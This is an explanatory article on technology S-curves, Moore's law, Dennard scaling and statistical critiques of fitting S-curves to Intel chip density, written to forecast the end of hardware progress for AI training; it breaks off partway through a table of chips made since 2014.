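# Technology S-curves, Moore's law and forecasting the end of hardware progress

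## Chips, Moore's law and the S-curve

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, and it describes an industry trend rather than a law of nature. Transistor counts have kept roughly to that pace for more than fifty years, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

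That steady trend spans a series of technologies, each replacing the last. Vacuum tubes replaced mechanical relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon, replaced individually wired transistors. A single technology tends to improve slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. Its performance plotted against time looks like a stretched S, so forecasters call this an S-curve. The overall trend can stay steady only while new technologies keep starting new S-curves.

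Chip progress matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI models on very large numbers of chips. How much computation they can buy with a given budget in 2030 or 2035 depends heavily on whether chips are still improving by then.

### Transistors and how factories print them

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the type that nearly all processors use, current flows between two contacts through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A third contact, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator. An energy barrier in the channel blocks nearly all of the current until a voltage on the gate lowers it. A few transistors make a logic circuit, which computes a simple function of ones and zeros. A processor combines enormous numbers of these circuits to add, multiply and move data.

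Most processors use CMOS (complementary metal oxide semiconductor) circuits. CMOS pairs two opposite kinds of transistor, so that one blocks current whenever the other conducts. The circuit draws appreciable power only while its output is changing, which is about 1% of the time even in a busy machine. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by the US National Research Council, estimates that CMOS reduces power use by a factor of more than 30 compared with the older style of circuit.

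Factories make chips on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, and draw the circuits with light in a process called lithography. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a reduced image of a mask onto it. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The film changes chemically where light hits it. A developer then washes part of the film away, and the next machine etches the bare areas, fills them with metal or implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory strips off the remaining film and repeats the cycle with the next mask, dozens of times.

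The narrowest line the optics can print is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. Ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm), with an NA of 1.35 and a k of 0.28, gives lines about 40 nm wide. Extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, with an NA of 0.33 and a k of 0.3, gives lines about 12 nm wide.

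One exposure prints every transistor in the image, so the cost of a wafer depends much more on the number of processing steps than on the number of transistors. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, wrote that the price of finished silicon had been around a billion dollars an acre, or about 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. If the price per area stays constant, doubling transistor density (transistors per square millimetre) halves the price of a transistor.

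Manufacturers give each new process a node name, such as "90 nm". The name once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but by 2006 the two matched only loosely. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) gives gate lengths of 50 to 70 nm for the 90 nm generation. Current names, such as N2 and A14 at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, do not correspond to any dimension, so transistor density is a better basis for forecasts.

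### What Moore claimed

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the components industry. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits made from separate parts, and the military was the main buyer. Moore (1965) answered with an argument about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Adding components to a chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a flaw ruins the whole chip. Cost per component therefore falls as a chip grows more complex, reaches a minimum, and rises again.

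In a simple model, the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component rises as manufacturing improves. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and flaws occur at random, on average one for every 50 components. A chip with n components then works with probability exp(−n/50), and each component on a working chip costs 10 × exp(n/50) / n dollars. That is 66 cents at 25 components, a minimum of 54 cents at 50, and 74 cents at 100. If engineers halve the rate of flaws, the minimum falls to 27 cents per component, at 100 components.

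Moore's doubling described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the largest number a laboratory could manage. He put this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to double every year, reaching about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The claim was precise, but he had little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five data points, from 1959 to 1964. "Moore's law is really about economics," he wrote in 2006. A new process that fits more transistors on a chip but makes each one more expensive would not satisfy his original law, though it would satisfy the popular version, which concerns only the number of transistors.

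The data had stayed close to his line up to 1975, when Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause. The component count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, largely the removal of wasted space between components. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips already packed their elements almost edge to edge. Without further gains from it, he expected the count to be doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His figures for chip size and line width support this, since a 640-fold rise over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

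Moore predicted the new rate correctly but expected it to begin later than it did. He thought charge-coupled devices, a type of memory chip, would sustain yearly doubling for another five years. But radiation from the packaging erased their stored data, Intel abandoned them after its first such product, and growth slowed to the new rate at once. The other commonly quoted doubling time, 18 months, comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was estimating computer performance rather than transistor counts.

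Companies also began to treat the trend as a target. Moore recalled that once they noticed a new process arriving every three years, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors, and miniaturisation sped up. The historical trend therefore reflects spending decisions as well as engineering limits, and a change in either could alter it.

### Dennard scaling and its failure

More transistors do not by themselves make a computer faster. For about three decades they brought extra speed without extra heat, and rules worked out by Robert Dennard's group at IBM explain why. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) examined the effect of dividing every dimension of a transistor, and every voltage on it, by the same factor κ, while raising the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by κ. They built transistors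 at two sizes with κ = 5, and the electrical curves of the small device matched those of the large one once they shrank the voltage and current scales by a factor of five.

A typical step from one process to the next had κ of about 1.4:

| Quantity | Changes by | At κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per mm² | κ² | 2.0 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
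| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 1.0 |

The last row shows Dennard scaling, in which twice as many circuits fit on the same area and run 1.4 times as fast, for about the same price and without making the chip hotter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without a rule like this, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip.

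The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) explains why the heat per square millimetre stays constant. Power per square millimetre is the number of circuits there, times the capacitance of each (the charge it needs per volt), times the clock rate, times the square of the voltage. These four factors change by κ², 1/κ, κ and 1/κ², so their product is 1, but only if the voltage falls by a factor of κ.

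The 1974 paper had already identified the weak point, which is that a transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and this leakage does not shrink with the device. Heat gives electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over the barrier, and the width of that spread depends only on temperature. By the National Research Council's figures, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, so engineers could keep lowering them for years. But a cut from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 100,000. By the 90 nm node, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, and designers largely stopped lowering the threshold. The supply voltage then had to stay up too, because a transistor's speed depends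 on the difference between the supply and threshold voltages.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, traced this in microprocessor data. Supply voltage fell in step with feature size from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres until the 130 nm node, then fell slowly if at all. With the voltage fixed, the same product becomes κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1 = κ², so power per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Dennard and colleagues reached the same result in 2006 and projected a fourfold rise over two generations. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) dates the end of automatic efficiency gains to around 2005.

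By then, designers had also used up most of the room to let processors run hotter. Through the 1990s they raised clock rates about twofold per generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised them only 1.4-fold. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mainly because of design choices like this. Air can cool a processor only up to about 130 watts. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, but its growth slowed sharply.

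Transistor density kept rising, and designers began using the extra transistors to add cores instead of making a single core more complex. The National Research Council compares Intel's i486 with the later Pentium 4 and finds that, with the effect of better manufacturing removed, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast but drew 23 times the power, or roughly four times the energy per instruction. Several simpler cores do more work for the same power than one complex core, provided the work can be split into parts that run in parallel.

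The two main kinds of processor use their transistors differently. A CPU (central processing unit) has a few complex cores and uses much of its area to finish one varied sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do many of them in parallel. GPUs could therefore keep using extra transistors to do more arithmetic after clock rates stalled, though each additional unit still needs power and data.

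### The logistic curve

Voltage levelled off while density kept growing, so "progress" in chips needs one curve for each quantity. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation:

T(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

T is the quantity at time t, for example transistor density. K is the ceiling, the value at which the curve levels off. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the midpoint, the date when T reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, T grows almost exponentially and doubles every ln(2)/r years. Its proportional growth rate at any time is r(1 − T/K), which falls as T approaches K. The absolute yearly gain is largest at the midpoint and declines afterward.

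The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is a convenient measure of how long the main rise lasts. Setting T/K to 0.1 gives exp(−r(t − m)) = 9, so the curve passes 10% at m − ln(9)/r. By symmetry, it passes 90% at m + ln(9)/r. The gap is 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.39/r. With r = 0.73 per year, the gap is about six years.

| Years from midpoint | Share of ceiling | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
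| −6 | 1.2% | 105% |
| −3 | 10% | 87% |
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| +3 | 90% | 5.5% |
| +6 | 99% | 0.6% |

Growth barely slows in the first half of the table, but six years later it has almost stopped. Someone with data only up to the second row would find it hard to tell this curve from an exponential, and even harder to estimate K. Researchers have nonetheless fitted curves of this form to the density of Intel's processors.

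Forecasting the end of hardware progress involves three questions: whether the current technology is levelling off, whether another will follow, and what continued progress or its end would mean for AI training. Answering the first requires a named quantity and an estimate of its ceiling, from data or from physics. On the second, a slowdown does not rule out a successor, because a single curve with r = 0.73 slows to a doubling time of ten years only about three years after its midpoint, and the next technology may just be late. A sensible definition of the end of progress therefore requires the doubling time to stay above ten years for five years. The third question concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into one model. Engineers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic on non-integer numbers) and rate a chip by how many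 it performs per second, in FLOP/s. Training compute depends on chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the run, so it can keep growing for a while after chips stop improving, as long as developers can pay for more chips and find the electricity to run them.

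## How a series of S-curves can produce steady growth

A series of S-curves can produce steady growth if each new technology has a higher ceiling and starts before the old one stops improving. The best performance available at each date then forms an overall trend called the envelope, which can keep rising after every older curve has levelled off.

### Foster, Kurzweil and Keller

Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, popularized linked S-curves among managers in the mid-1980s, chiefly through his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Further research gains little for a company near the top of its curve but a lot for a rival on a newer one, so newcomers often overtake established firms when the technology changes. In a 2008 interview with Consulting Magazine, *guru built for destruction*, Foster similarly described technological discontinuities as the periods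 when competitive leadership changes.

Foster plotted performance against research effort rather than time. If an industry doubles its research spending every few years, performance can level off when plotted against effort and still rise steadily over time. A forecaster who has only dates and performance figures cannot tell whether a technology has room left to improve or whether companies are paying far more for each further gain.

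In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to a century of computing by plotting the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers. These machines used five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. Speaking at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that every paradigm follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over when the old one runs out of room. His example was the vacuum tube, which manufacturers shrank until they could shrink it no further, and which was then replaced by a different kind of device, the transistor.

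Kurzweil's envelope grows faster than a steady exponential. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional computing would take over. That date was too early, because manufacturers have introduced several denser processes since 2019.

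Jim Keller, who has worked on processors at AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel, divides progress much more finely. In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described Moore's law as the combined effect of thousands of innovations, each with diminishing returns. In his account, better light sources, new materials, new transistor shapes and tighter layouts each have a small S-curve that starts and finishes at a different time.

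### The arithmetic of the envelope

Suppose each technology has a ceiling R times as high as the one before it and reaches its midpoint Δ years later. At its midpoint each technology stands at half its own ceiling, so performance rises by a factor of R from one midpoint to the next. The doubling time of the envelope is therefore:

D = Δ × ln(2) / ln(R)

If each curve's ceiling is ten times the previous one's and the midpoints are nine years apart, the doubling time D is 9 × 0.693 / 2.303, or 2.7 years. If the midpoints are twelve years apart, D is 3.6 years. Over 36 years, the first series improves 10,000-fold and the second 1,000-fold.

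The growth rate of the individual curves does not appear in the formula. It affects only the path between midpoints, which is far from smooth. The next table uses r = 0.73 and midpoints nine years apart.

| Year | A (ceiling 10) | B (ceiling 100) | C (ceiling 1,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
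| 9 | 10.0 | 50 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 90 | 12 | 90 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 99 | 101 | 101 |
| 18 | 10.0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |

The best available performance rises tenfold every nine years, as the formula requires, but most of the rise comes in three of those years. From about year 3 until B overtakes A, just before year 6, the doubling time is above ten years. If the midpoints were twelve years apart, this slow period would last nearly six years and meet the five-year definition of an end to progress, even though B was about to overtake A. A forecaster therefore has to look at technologies that are still behind the leader. In year 3, B performs at about an eighth of A's level but is doubling every year.

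If engineers never develop C, the best available performance is 99 in year 15 and levels off at 100. Up to that point, the best available performance is the same with or without C, so no curve fitted to it could show whether C would be developed.

Steady growth also needs the ceiling to rise by a similar factor each time. The doubling times, in years, change as follows when the jumps get smaller:

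| Rise in the ceiling | Midpoints 9 years apart | Midpoints 12 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 5-fold | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 2-fold | 9.0 | 12.0 |

In the bottom right-hand case, a new technology arrives on schedule every twelve years, but progress still counts as having ended under the ten-year test. Kurzweil's accelerating trend requires shorter and shorter gaps between technologies. If each jump is tenfold, doubling times of three, two and one years require gaps of 10, 6.6 and 3.3 years between the midpoints of successive S-curves.

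His five paradigms did not arrive at regular intervals. Relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits all entered computing between about 1940 and the early 1960s, and nothing has displaced the integrated circuit since. Most of the growth in computing has therefore come from improvements within one paradigm, which supports Keller's finer division.

Keller's version requires the gains from separate innovations to multiply. If each innovation raises performance by 1%, 70 of them double it, and the industry needs 35 a year for a two-year doubling. If each one added a fixed amount, the second doubling would take twice as many innovations as the first, and performance would grow in a straight line. Chip improvements do multiply to a large extent. Moore's 1975 breakdown, for example, multiplied the gains from larger chips, finer lines and tighter layouts.

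Many small innovations also give a smoother trend. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of 35 a year, about two-thirds of two-year periods contain between 62 and 78 of them, and performance in those periods rises between 1.85-fold and 2.17-fold. Small jumps at regular intervals also nearly remove the standstill. If each jump doubles the ceiling and the jumps come every 2.7 years, the average doubling time is the same as in the table of A, B and C, and the doubling time at any moment stays below six years.

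This smoothing requires the innovations to be independent, but innovations in chips often are not. When leakage stopped engineers from lowering the voltage, every improvement that relied on transistors using less energy per switch lost value at the same time.

### Why the next curve should arrive

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a new technology should appear at the right time, or why its ceiling should be ten times higher. Kurzweil offers several reasons. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he says the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the current one become apparent. He also argues that engineers use the tools of one generation to build the next, and that cheaper computing attracts more money for research.

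The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gives no reason why the successors to shrinking transistors should cut the cost of computing at the same rate. Kurzweil projects the past trend through a change of technology, and economists distrust such projections when the structure that produced the trend is changing. The objection is a good one because pressure gives companies a reason to search for a successor but does not determine when they will find one or how much better it will be.

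Within a single paradigm, the industry's use of Moore's law as a target better explains why advances arrive regularly, and Mollick (2006) notes that meeting the target reinforced the law. Equipment makers and chip makers can prepare for the same date if they all expect the same next step. A shared target helps much less when nobody knows which device will replace the transistor.

### Disk drives and other tests of the model

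Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested S-curves on the disk-drive industry in two papers published in 1992. He thought the model was useful for describing how one technology replaces another across an industry, and asked whether it could also help a single firm plan. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I* deals with components, such as the heads that read and write data. Christensen found that progress with a technology often levelled off at some firms but not others. IBM, for instance, moved early from ferrite heads to thin-film heads, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept raising the density of their drives with ferrite.

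A firm that believes an old component is near its ceiling may cut research on it, and progress then stops because of the cut. Chip forecasts have the same problem, since a curve fitted only to Intel's processors may reflect Intel's decisions and difficulties as well as the limits of silicon.

Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) examines architecture, the way a product combines its components. The disk-drive industry moved from 14-inch disks to 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch ones. Christensen found that new firms had an advantage in architectural innovation but not in component innovation, which narrows Foster's claim about attackers. The smaller drives stored less than makers of large computers wanted, so their first buyers were makers of smaller machines. On a chart of storage capacity, these drives would have looked like failures. GPUs similarly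 sold to gamers long before AI developers bought them in large numbers. A forecaster who tracks one measure in one market can miss a new curve.

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, tested whether technologies follow an S-curve, using performance data on 14 technologies in four markets: desktop memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. Most did not follow a single S-curve but improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no progress followed by sharp jumps. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never did, and some new technologies were better than the old ones from the start.

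*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work with 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets, or about 32 years of data per technology. Its model, called Step and Wait, estimates how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how large its next jump will be. The model predicted performance better than traditional S-shaped models. In each of the six markets, Moore's law failed for at least one technology. Companies release products at intervals, which creates some steps in any record of product launches but does not explain flat stretches lasting many years.

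These results weaken the S-curve as a description of individual technologies more than the idea of an envelope, which needs only a succession of improvements. They do make the timing harder to predict, because a long flat stretch can be either a limit or a pause before the next improvement. Forecasters have nonetheless kept using smooth curves. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 relevant studies and found that growth curves remained popular. They also noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

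### What happened to particle accelerators

Particle accelerators, which physicists use to collide high-energy beams of particles, are the best-known parallel to Moore's law. *Big and Small* (Ekers 2009) describes how each accelerator technology since 1930 gave exponential growth in beam energy up to a ceiling, and then physicists introduced another. The highest energy reached by any of these technologies rose by a factor of 10 billion in 60 years. That is 33 doublings, or one every 1.8 years, slightly faster than Moore's law.

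The trend has since broken down. The Tevatron, near Chicago, reached a collision energy of 1.8 teraelectronvolts (TeV) in 1986. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a planned 40 TeV machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, after its estimated cost rose sharply. The Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, reached 7 TeV in 2010, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. Its design limit is 14 TeV, and CERN's next major upgrade will increase the number of collisions instead of their energy.

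From 1986 to 2022 the record collision energy rose 7.6-fold, doubling about every 12 years. Historical plots of the trend often use a different measure, the energy that one beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary target. This grows with the square of the collision energy, so it doubled about every six years over the same period. By either measure, growth has ended under the definition used for chips, because the collision energy rose by less than 5% from 2015 to 2022.

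Physicists still had designs for new accelerators when they ran out of funders willing to pay for the next one. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science whose work Ekers uses, argued that research fields escape limits on resources by moving from individuals to institutes, then to national and finally international facilities. The Large Hadron Collider is already an international project, so there is no larger group of funders. A technology with a higher ceiling extends the envelope only if someone pays to build it, and the same is true of new chip factories.

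Ekers's other example is the sensitivity of radio telescopes, which rose 100,000-fold after 1940 as astronomers moved from single large dishes to arrays of smaller ones. He gives a doubling time of three years, although a rise of that size over the 69 years to 2009 implies about four.

Examples like these tend to come from fields that succeeded. Price listed three outcomes for a field that reaches a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a reorganisation or new technology starts another period of growth. Ekers concludes, in what he calls a simplified version, that the fields still active today are those that kept growing exponentially. If so, long exponentials drawn from active fields are little help in estimating how often a successor fails to arrive. Ekers's 2009 list included accelerators, which would not qualify now.

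### Tuomi's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

The case for chips also depends on how strong the evidence for Moore's law is. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that the law "never was valid". His first complaint is that its meaning kept changing. In 1975 Moore switched from describing the chips with the lowest cost per component to describing the most complex ones. Other people later applied the law to processor speed, the power of whole computers and the price of computing, usually with a doubling time of 18 months.

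Tuomi also disputes the evidence that Moore presented in 1975. The newest chip in Moore's data was a memory with 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Using 32,000 only lengthens the doubling time since 1959 from 12 months to 12.8, but it halves the growth that Moore attributed to clever design, from a factor of 100 to 50.

Tuomi used Intel's own figures for microprocessors. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. If the number had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million. Assuming a doubling every two years overestimates the count by only about 10 million.

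A chip's date can be as uncertain as its transistor count. Manufacturers introduced 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that 1983, when shipments were high, may be a better date for a law about the cheapest chips. Moving a data point by seven years can change a fitted trend considerably.

Estimates of how fast prices fell vary even more. Economists adjust prices for quality by estimating what a machine of the same speed and memory would have cost a year earlier. Studies available around 1990 found that these adjusted prices had fallen by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi converts this to a halving every 45 to 32 months, but the correct figures are 37 to 23 months, still slower than a halving every 18 months. For the late 1990s he cites one estimate that desktop computer prices fell 41% a year and another that personal computer prices fell 17% a year. These give halving times of 16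 and 45 months for nearly the same period.

Kurzweil published a response, and KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a debate between the two men at a conference that year. He says his argument concerns the speed of computation per dollar across several technologies and does not depend on Moore's law. In his 2001 essay, he had already called this a better measure than transistor size because it includes improvements in computer design.

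This answers the complaint about transistor counts but not the evidence on prices, which is relevant to the measure Kurzweil chose. One series that Tuomi cites does support acceleration. In it, desktop prices fell by 18% a year up to 1989, 34% a year up to 1994 and 41% a year up to 1999. But the fall in memory chip prices slowed, from 41% a year in the late 1970s to 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. Neither series settles the matter, because the price of a desktop computer also includes its disk, screen and keyboard, and a memory chip does no computing.

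Tuomi's transistor counts support a weaker conclusion than his own. The count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months, almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975. The long-run trend held even though the rate over shorter periods varied by a factor of more than two. Tuomi notes that most of the Pentium 4's transistors were cache memory, which packs more densely than logic and which Intel had begun to put on the processor chip. Someone who started from the Pentium II, with its 7.5 million transistors in 1997, and assumed the 54-month doubling time would continue would have expected about 13 million by late 2000, less than a third of the actual number.

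## Fitting S-curves to chip density and testing the forecast

Transistor counts like the ones Tuomi used rise both when manufacturers shrink transistors and when they make chips larger. Dividing the count by the chip's area isolates the shrinking. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, did this for 55 years of chips and then asked whether S-curves, which biologists use for growing populations, described the result better than Moore's law. They cite Victor and Ausubel's *DRAMs as Model Organisms for Study of Technological Evolution* (2002) as reporting the same tendency to level off in memory chips.

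Anyone with a list of chips can repeat the procedure. The data end in 2013, so chips released since then provide a test of its forecast.

### The data and the three models

Burg and Ausubel used early integrated circuits from Fairchild and later processors from Intel, the two companies with the longest public record. They kept only the densest chip for each year from 1959 to 2013, because older designs stay on sale for years and including them would have hidden how far manufacturing had advanced. The series stops in 2013 because Intel then stopped routinely publishing transistor counts and die areas (the die is the piece of silicon itself).

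Transistor counts doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's own figures. Die area doubled every 8.3 years. Together, the later growth in counts and the growth in die area imply that density doubled about every 33 months, and fitting density directly gave the same result. About a quarter of the later growth in transistor counts therefore came from larger chips.

They then fitted three models to density. One uses two exponentials to represent Moore's law with a single change of pace. The other two add logistic curves together, so each new curve starts from the ceiling of the one before.

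| Model | Parameters | Best fit | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials | 5 | Doubling in 17 months, then in 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two S-curves | 6 | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | 18 | Midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

Each S-curve has three parameters: a ceiling, a growth rate and a midpoint. The exponentials have two levels, two rates and the date of the change. A computer search tried random sets of parameters, kept the sets that fitted best and varied those again. It measured errors in the logarithm of density, so a 10% error counted equally in 1965 and 2005.

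In the model with two S-curves, each curve takes 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In the model with six, the climb takes about six years on average and raises density at least tenfold, and then density hardly grows for at least three years. In this model, transistors shrank quickly during only two-thirds of their history.

### What the AICc scores mean

A model with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, even if the extra parameters only follow noise. The corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc, makes a model pay for them:

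AICc = 2k − 2 ln(L) + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data are under the best-fitting version of the model. A better fit raises L, which lowers the score, but extra parameters raise the score. The last term corrects for small samples and grows quickly as k approaches n. With 55 points, the total penalty for parameters is about 14 for two S-curves and 55 for six, so the model with six must fit much better to get the lower score.

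A lower score is better, and only the difference between two scores on the same data is meaningful. A model that scores d points worse has exp(−d/2) times the support of its rival. At face value, the 14-point gap between the exponentials and the two S-curves corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1, and the 6-point gap between two S-curves and six corresponds to odds of only 20 to 1.

The exponentials did badly because every chip since 1999 lies above the fitted line, and 15 years of errors in the same direction suggest that the model has the wrong shape. But a third exponential, starting in the 1990s, would have removed much of that error with only three more parameters, and Burg and Ausubel did not report testing one. Their scores show that one change in growth rate is too few to describe the data, but not that density follows S-curves.

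### Weak points in the fit

The model with six S-curves has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly points, or about three points per parameter. If some years had no suitable chip, there are fewer points, and AICc's penalty for extra parameters rises steeply. By a rough calculation from the published fitting errors, the standard least-squares version of AICc would rank six S-curves below two if there were fewer than about 30 points.

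With 55 points, the same formula and the same errors give scores of roughly −280, −358 and −476, which are far from the published ones. The order of the models is unchanged, but the published gaps can't be reliably converted into odds without knowing how Burg and Ausubel calculated the scores.

The six-curve fit is also suspiciously good. If the errors are in the log units used for fitting, this model is typically off by 2% on a chip's density, compared with 8% for two S-curves and 18% for the exponentials. Density figures are not accurate to 2%. Intel gave two transistor counts for its 2011 Sandy Bridge processor, 995 million in the circuit diagram and 1.16 billion in the physical layout, a 17% difference. A model that fits such data to within 2% is probably fitting noise in the transistor counts.

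A more basic problem is how Burg and Ausubel found the waves. Their program searched the density series for a steep rise followed by several years in which the curve nearly leveled off, and it gave preference to flat stretches. They used the results as starting values for the fit, then tested the fit on the same series. The AICc penalty accounts for the 18 parameters but not for the search. The flat years after each wave are also weak evidence, because the program's search favored them.

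They confirmed the waves by smoothing the data to reduce noise and then looking for points where growth began to slow. However, statisticians showed in the 1920s that smoothing purely random numbers by averaging them can produce regular-looking waves. A fairer test would generate many artificial series with steady growth and realistic noise, run the same program on each and count the waves. If artificial series often produced five or six, the waves in the Intel data would be weak evidence of real S-curves.

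Burg and Ausubel defend the fit by matching the waves to inventions, including the planar transistor, the silicon gate and deep-ultraviolet lithography. But they made these matches after seeing the dates, and there were so many inventions to choose from that they could have found a plausible match for almost any date. They hedge several of the matches with "perhaps", and one of the causes they name, the 80486, is a processor rather than a manufacturing method.

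The tables also contain errors: three estimates lie outside their own confidence intervals. The ceiling of the 1979 curve appears as 3.0, with an interval of 3.45 to 3.50. The last of the six waves has a ceiling of 9.95 and an interval of 6.9 to 7.0, and the wave before it has a ceiling of 5.83 and an interval of 5.7 to 5.8. The 3.0 and 9.95 are probably misprints for 3.5 and 6.95, since the text describes the earlier ceiling as about half the later one, which is 7.0.

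### Ceilings in log units

Those ceilings are base-10 logarithms of transistors per square millimetre, so a small difference between two ceilings is a large difference in density. A ceiling of 7.0 means 10^7, or 10 million. Going from 3.0 to 3.5 multiplies the density by about three, and going from 6.95 to 9.95 multiplies it by 1,000. Anyone who copied the misprinted 9.95 into a forecast would expect a ceiling of 9 billion transistors per square millimetre instead of 9 million.

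The interval for the 2008 curve, 6.96 to 7.03 on the log scale, runs from 9.1 to 10.7 million in ordinary units. That is narrow for a ceiling that no chip in the data had reached.

In log units, the 1979 curve levelled off at 3.5, half the final ceiling of 7.0. In actual density, it levelled off at about 3,200 transistors per square millimetre, or 0.03% of the final ceiling of 10 million.

The S-curve describes density itself, not its logarithm. If it described the logarithm, density at the 2008 midpoint would be halfway between 3.5 and 7.0 on the log scale, or about 180,000 transistors per square millimetre. Intel had already passed that in 2000 with the Pentium 4, which had 42 million transistors on 217 square millimetres. As a curve of density, it has its 2008 midpoint at 5 million per square millimetre and reaches 9.1 million, 91% of the ceiling, by 2013. Intel's Haswell processor of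 that year had 1.4 billion transistors on 177 square millimetres, or 7.9 million per square millimetre.

### Chips made since 2014

The table compares later chips with the 10 million ceiling. The values in its last column start from Haswell in 2013 and double every 33 months, the later rate in the exponential model.

| Chip | Year | Manufacturer | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Millions per mm² | 33-month doubling |
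|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core M | 2014 | Intel | 1.3 | 82 | 16 | 10 |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | TSMC | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | 17 |
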